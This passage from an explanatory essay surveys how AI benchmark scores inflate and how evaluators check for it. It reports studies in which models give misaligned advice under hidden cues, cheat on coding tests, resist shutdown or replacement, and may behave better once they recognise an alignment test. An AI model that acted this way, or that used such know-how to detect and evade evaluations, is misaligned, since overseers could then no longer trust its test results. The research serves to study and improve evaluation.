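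Equal preparation measures what models could do after training, but many users want to know what a model does now. For them, a newer model's greater familiarity with multiple-choice questions or arithmetic may be a real benefit. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and enough suitable training data. It needs particular care with behavioural suites. If an evaluator trained every model on imitations of HANS, they might all score 100%, which would make the comparison useless. The evaluator would then have to compare them on kinds of test not used in the preparation. Training models on imitations of honeypot scenarios could erase the warning signs those tests are meant to reveal.

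The choice of training data can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs no separate training set. They use reinforcement learning to train the model first on one question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. In the second stage, they reward the model when its attempts agree with each other.

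They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other developers had made by training it further for reasoning. In published results, the further-trained models led the original by an average of 27 points. After the same preparation, the average lead almost disappeared. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill model made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept an advantage, so the method does not erase every difference.

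One reason for caution is that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself led to collapse in experiments by Shafayat and colleagues. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by preparing models on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite over half of MATH-500, so both halves were probably in its training data, and some of its improvement could have come from recovering remembered answers. The AIME 2025 problems are better evidence because they are newer than the model, and the average gap was small there too.

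### Changing the cues

A model may also behave well on the tests because they all share some surface feature, or all lack a feature that would trigger bad behaviour. To check, an evaluator asks the same question with and without the feature and compares the results.

The clearest demonstration comes from research on narrow harmful data rather than on training with tests. A language model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also begin to give harmful advice or praise dictators. One proposed remedy is to mix the harmful examples with ordinary helpful ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on such mixtures and asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even with up to 90% insecure code in the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned.

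The researchers then added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, and with 90%, 25.0% were. For GPT-4.1, also trained on 20% insecure code, the template raised the share of misaligned answers from at most 2.1% to 31.2%. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

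Another experiment used more closely matched questions. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the ones for fish contained poison. With poison in 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead.

The method also applies to training on tests, because there too training may tie a behaviour to features of the training data, and an evaluation can't reveal this unless those features change. With honeypots the direction would be reversed. The cue would switch good behaviour on, so the evaluator would keep the opportunity to misbehave and remove whatever makes the scenario look like the training examples. For a hate speech detector trained on HateCheck, the evaluator could put spaces between the letters in half of a set of harmless posts.

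Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. They trained 11 models with simulated users, some of whom rewarded advice that pleased them even if it would harm them later. In one setting, these users could be recognised by how strongly their messages sought approval. The score was

$$\text{gap} = \text{harm to users who show the cue} - \text{harm to other users}.$$

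In one example from this setting, a trained model encouraged an aspiring fashion model to start smoking to stay thin, but offered a cautious new parent healthier ways to relax. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would develop a large gap.

The main difficulty is that evaluators have to guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues knew what was in the training data, but an outsider may have to try many features, and finding no difference rules out only the features tried. Changing a feature can also change the meaning of the question, so the evaluator should test both versions on a comparable model that did not have the suspect training. Averages can also hide problems. On one question, GPT-4o's misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code grew, although the average over all eight questions rose.

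### Checking whether tests look real

In alignment tests, the most worrying cues are those that let the model recognise it is being tested. Researchers can measure how easily a capable model distinguishes records of tests from records of real use, instead of counting a model's remarks about being tested.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measure how realistic tests produced by Petri are. In these tests, one AI model sets up a situation for another. The researchers give a language model judge the record of a test and the record of a real session, and ask which one is the test. They repeat this with many real sessions and calculate the "realism win rate", the share of pairs in which the judge was wrong. If the judge could not tell the records apart, the rate would be about 50%.

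One study used five scenarios in which a coding assistant faces a software test it can't pass and has been told not to change. With ordinary Petri, the win rate was 4.6%, so the judge nearly always recognised the staged session. The rate rose to 32.8% when the AI running the scenario could use genuine system prompts, tool descriptions and program code.

In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the story itself made it recognisable as a test, so more realistic surroundings left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the genuine materials raised it only to 19.3%.

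At the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of suspicion more directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They took tasks from the institute's own use of the coding assistant Claude Code and re-created them in a simulated environment. Because the tasks were the same, a judge could recognise the simulation only by its environment. The best model they tried as a judge was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the simulated tasks offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model judged them more test-like than real sessions.

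A test can still be valid when its task makes the model suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that if the model would meet the same strange request in real use, it would be equally suspicious there, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. But models do not yet perform many high-stakes tasks in real use, so there is nothing to compare those tests with.

The choice of real sessions also affects the win rate. Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 real sessions in each comparison set, and their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they were harmful or unusual. If all the real sessions are routine programming, the judge can find the test just by picking the more dramatic session.

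A low win rate shows that a test is recognisable, but it doesn't show whether the score is inflated. To check for inflation, the evaluator has to make the test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kissane and colleagues did this for Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant change in how often it cheated on the coding tasks. Recognising the test may have made no difference to this behaviour, but a judge still identified the improved tests in about two-thirds of pairs, and the researchers suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is not in a test.

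### Matching the check to the suspicion

Evaluators can rarely afford every check, so it helps to start from the likely cause of the inflation.

| Possible cause of inflation | Checks that can reveal it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised test items | Retro-holdout or private half; completion test | Later training that removes the exact wording |
| Developers picked the luckiest of many models | Retro-holdout or private half | Too few cases to measure a small gap |
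| The model trained on paraphrases or imitations of the tests | A different benchmark for the same ability; equal preparation | A new set so similar that its score rises too |
| The model has had more practice with the format | Equal preparation; the same questions in another format | Preparation data that suit some models better than others |
| The model relies on a surface feature of the tests | Changed cues | A feature nobody thought to change |
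| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Realism check, then a more realistic version of the test | Scenarios that look staged in any setting |
| The model exploits something the scoring overlooks | A benchmark with a different method of scoring | New cases with the same scoring |

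## Using test feedback with less overfitting

Developers could avoid most score inflation by never training on tests or on anything that resembles them. But a model sometimes fails a test only because its training data lacked a certain kind of example, and in that case adding such examples is the right fix.

### Finding out why a model fails

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether missing examples are the cause. They take a model that does well on its ordinary test set and badly on a challenge set, train it further on a few challenge examples, and then score it on the unused examples of both sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

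- The challenge score rises to about the level of the ordinary score, which stays high. The original training data probably lacked such examples.
- Neither score changes. The model cannot adapt to these cases even after seeing some, so the weakness probably lies in the model.
- The ordinary score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because one contains an artefact that the other lacks.

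One of their models was ESIM, a pre-BERT inference model trained on MultiNLI. In one challenge set, every hypothesis ended with "and false is not true", which adds a negation without changing the meaning. After training on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on ordinary and challenge examples, and it still did well on the ordinary ones. It hardly improved on misspelt words, even in a version that processed words letter by letter.

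A set of problems about numbers produced the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its ordinary score fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found a more plausible explanation, since three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on questions about tables, where training on a few hundred altered examples improved the scores on altered tests and lowered them on the original ones.

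Even the first outcome does not prove that the model has gained the intended ability. Every example in the negation set had the same phrase added, so ESIM may have learned only to ignore that phrase. Inoculation can help developers decide whether to collect more data or change the model, but as Luz de Araujo and Roth point out, the resulting challenge score is only a seen score.

### What BERT learned from HANS-style examples

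When McCoy and colleagues added their 30,000 HANS-style pairs to BERT's training data, its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples did not fall (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before). To find out how much BERT had learned beyond the templates, they repeated the training five times, leaving out six of the 30 HANS sentence types each time so that each type was left out once.

The published results for the missing types give these averages:

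| Sentence types | Ordinary training only | HANS-style training without the type | HANS-style training with all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut gives the wrong answer (15 types) | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| Shortcut gives the right answer (15 types) | 98% | 73% | 100% |
| All 30 types | 55% | 64% | 100% |

BERT became less dependent on the shortcuts. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 93% on pairs such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", a type it had not trained on. But it also began to reject valid inferences. Its accuracy on pairs such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran" fell from 100% to 3%.

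On passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passive sentences labelled "not entailed", so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". The same negative transfer occurred with the paraphrase questions about dating and lying.

The most encouraging result came from a test set that other researchers built, with a different vocabulary and a construction that HANS lacks. Each premise compares two things, such as a cat and a dog, and the hypothesis swaps them. On the pairs where word overlap is misleading, training on HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

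Developers need this kind of transfer only if the tests stand for something broader. For narrow faults, such as one specific jailbreak, Kutasov and colleagues accept direct training.

### Mixing in ordinary data

The BERT models in the HANS experiments trained on ordinary and test-like examples together, whereas the hate speech detectors that got worse on real tweets had trained on HateCheck alone in their second stage. In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared three training arrangements by average score on ordinary test data. Models scored 67.52 when they trained on ordinary data and then on the test suite alone, 76.33 when they trained on a mixture of both from the start, and 87.98 when they trained on ordinary data and then on a mixture.

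These averages cover three tasks and eight training methods, and a few extreme results dominate them. The average for training on the suite alone is low mainly because five of the eight reading-comprehension models collapsed. On the other two tasks, it was 85.1, higher than the 82.3 for the mixture from the start. The mixture from the start did badly only with some of the special methods. With plain training, it averaged 89.5 over the three tasks, compared with 88.7 for the later mixture and 89.2 for models that never trained on the suite. So the evidence for including ordinary data is strong, but the order matters little unless developers use one of those special methods.

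Preserving ordinary accuracy does not prevent overfitting to the tests. The next table shows results for plain ordinary training followed by training on a mixture. The pass rates are estimates calculated from the published $G$ scores in the same way as before.

| Task | Ordinary score, before and after | Pass rate before | Seen pass rate after | Held-out classes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.7, 90.8 | 60.5% | 97.2% | 72.0% |
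| Paraphrase | 91.3, 91.8 | 63.2% | 96.8% | 64.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 84.6, 83.4 | 56.3% | 97.3% | 51.3% |

The mixture almost eliminated the damage to ordinary performance, but the gap between seen and held-out classes remained between 25 and 46 points. For sentiment, the held-out pass rate was lower than after training on the suite alone (72.0%, compared with 79.6%). The film reviews in the mixture are all labelled positive or negative, which may have made the model less likely to give the neutral answers that the suite often requires. A developer who mixes in ordinary data therefore still needs held-out tests, and may need them more, because overfitting no longer shows up as a drop in ordinary accuracy.

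### Training methods that discourage shortcuts

The special methods in the comparison were general techniques for helping models cope with unfamiliar data. The main ones work as follows:

- Dropout switches off a random share of the model's internal connections or units at each training step, so that it cannot rely too heavily on any few of them. The researchers tripled the usual share, from 10% to 30%.
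- Linear probing freezes the model except for its last layer, which turns its internal representation of the text into an answer. A variant does this first and then trains the whole model.
- Invariant risk minimisation divides the training data into groups and looks for features that have the same relationship with the label in every group. A shortcut that works in only some groups should then lose its appeal.
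- Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss.
- Fish favours changes to the parameters that reduce the loss in several groups at once. It does this by rewarding agreement between the groups' gradients, the directions in which each group's loss would change fastest.

For the last three, Luz de Araujo and Roth treated each functionality as a group.

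No method was best for every task and every kind of held-out test. Ordinary training followed by a mixture with more dropout had the highest average $G$ over all tasks and kinds of test, but it was only 0.4 points above plain training (79.17 against 78.77). On held-out classes, it scored highest for sentiment (85.78, against 80.35 for plain training), but its 74.13 for paraphrase was slightly below the 74.70 of a model that had never trained on the suite. No method significantly improved on that model for reading comprehension on these classes.

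Only linear probing, invariant risk minimisation and Fish kept the reading-comprehension model from collapsing when it trained on the suite alone. But when the model trained on a mixture of suite and ordinary data from the start, invariant risk minimisation reduced the ordinary reading score to 10.94. The researchers suspect that the model saw too little ordinary data, because the method treated all of it as one of up to 54 groups.

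Linear probing after ordinary training was safe because the model learned so little from the suite. With the mixture, its ordinary sentiment accuracy was 92.20%, the highest of all, but its $G$ for held-out classes was 72.94, the same as without the suite.

The comparison may understate these methods, since the researchers used settings from earlier work instead of tuning each one. Still, they advised against training on behavioural tests with the technology of the time, and offered their held-out scores for measuring whether better algorithms change that.

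A more direct remedy is to look for shortcuts in the training data before using it. According to an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the team tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began to ask for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?".

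The team then built a three-step scan. A language model lists recurring patterns in batches of training examples, a second step merges the lists, and a third counts how often each pattern occurs in a larger sample. In one dataset, over 20% of the responses began by validating the user's feelings. The researchers suspected that this habit was making the model more likely to endorse users' delusions. Removing those examples reduced the habit from 26% to 20% of the model's responses, but did not improve its score on the test for endorsing delusions. A model can therefore pick up a pattern from its training data without any change in the test score that developers are watching.

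### Teaching the specification before the examples

Another approach teaches the model new information before training it on any demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a set of examples usually fits several rules. For instance, a model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie could be learning a preference for affordable things, American things or just cream cheese.

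The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on synthetic documents about one specification, and then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. The documents affected how each model generalised from those conversations. The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other became more favourable to American positions in politics and culture.

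They then applied the method to the agentic misalignment tests, using a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It covered how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. After training on the documents, the models trained on ordinary conversations that followed the specification. The comparison method used such conversations, with written reasoning, but no documents.

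| Model | Misaligned before training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The tests had a very different format from the training data. Each training conversation had a single question and answer, while in the tests the model worked through a long series of company emails, used tools and discovered for itself that it might be replaced. To behave well, it also had to accept being replaced. Memorised replies would have been of little use, as was also the case with the advice dataset that Anthropic used on Claude.

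The tests were much closer in subject, since the specification dealt with fear of replacement and the tests threatened the model with replacement. In BELUGA's terms, this is more like a new format for a covered class than a held-out class. The result shows that what the model learned carried over from chats to actions, but we can't infer from a 5% rate on these tests how the model would behave if it were tempted to flatter a user or cheat on a programming task.

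The documents also gave a smaller advantage with more conversations to learn from. On Qwen3-32B, the comparison method caught up as Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations towards 80,000. Both methods then had misalignment rates near zero, so the tests could no longer show which was better.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) held out rules in a way closer to cross-functional analysis. They invented a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages and trained models on documents describing all seven clauses. Later training examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the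 charter documents, so the seen score could not have measured what the documents contributed.

A small amount of contrary data could undo the effect. In another experiment, every training example fitted both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew, and the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often, so an evaluator who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change. The researchers ran most conditions only once, in a simple invented setting, using public methods that may be worse than those companies have.

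Other attempts have had mixed results. At Google DeepMind, training on conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four alignment tests, each of which differed from the training data in at least one respect, such as using tools or lasting several turns. Adding documents helped on most of the four. The team spent many weeks of staff time before it got any positive results from documents, and early versions lost some of their abilities. That loss made the alignment tests harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer use its tools can't do harm with them.

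Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning. Two of the three resulting models did somewhat worse than the original on the agentic misalignment tests. None of the constitutions had a rule about self-preservation, so this result fits the suspicion that the close match in subject helped Li and colleagues, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

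### A working procedure

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for training on test feedback, but the experiments so far support five precautions, each with a drawback.

Developers should split the tests by kind of behaviour before any training begins. If they wait until they see results, they may be tempted to hold out the kinds the model already handles well. Cases that look alike but have opposite labels, such as the dating and lying questions, should stay on the same side of the split so that the model doesn't train on only one of them. The drawback is that developers can't use the held-out kinds to repair the model, even if it fails them badly.

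Holding out each class in turn makes better use of the tests, but it takes one training run per class, which is practical for a model the size of BERT but rarely for a large language model. Developers can instead hold out two or three classes once, but the result then depends heavily on which classes they choose. They can repeat a smaller experiment with different splits to see how much the choice matters. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, randomly split 144 tasks for AI agents three times, each time training on half and testing on the other half. This guards against a lucky split, but a random split could put similar risks in both halves.

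The second precaution is to keep a private test set for the final evaluation and use other tests for everyday decisions. Ideally, people outside the training team write the private set, in a different style from the development tests, and report only an overall result. For everyday decisions, Google DeepMind used an AI auditor that adapts its approach during each conversation, because the team thought that repeatedly improving the model against any of its other tests was much more likely to cause overfitting.

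A private test set large enough to detect small differences takes a lot of work to write, and it becomes less useful each time developers act on a result. Keeping it secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, such as the wrong labels that Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected in the paraphrase suite.

When a language model grades the answers, the final grade should come from a judge that played no part in training. Plaut used two judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, to build separate sets of training data, then scored each trained model with the judge that had not graded its training data. The model therefore could not raise its score by exploiting quirks specific to the judge used in training. This required two sets of grades and twice as many training runs. Both judges worked from the same written criteria, so they would still overlook the same omissions. Developers can check for this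 by having people read a sample of the answers without the criteria. When a program checks the constraints, the separate judge should assess whether the answer fulfils the user's request.

Tests also become less informative with repeated use. Once developers have trained on a test or its imitations, or have tuned the model against it many times, they should treat it as training material and write a replacement. The replacement needs to change more than the names in the old template, so a new honeypot scenario needs a different story as well as different characters. Replacing tests makes scores hard to compare over time, because the new tests may be easier or harder. Running a few older models on both versions can reveal a difference in difficulty, as with the rebuilt TruthfulQA questions, but someone has to keep those models available and pay for the extra runs.

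Finally, developers should report the seen and held-out scores side by side, along with the score before training on the tests and the score on ordinary data. The table on mixed training above gives all of these for each task. Developers should also explain how they made the split.

This kind of report makes the model look less impressive than a rival whose developers publish only the seen score. It can also help other developers train for the held-out kinds of test, so it is safer to describe those kinds in general terms and keep the test cases private.
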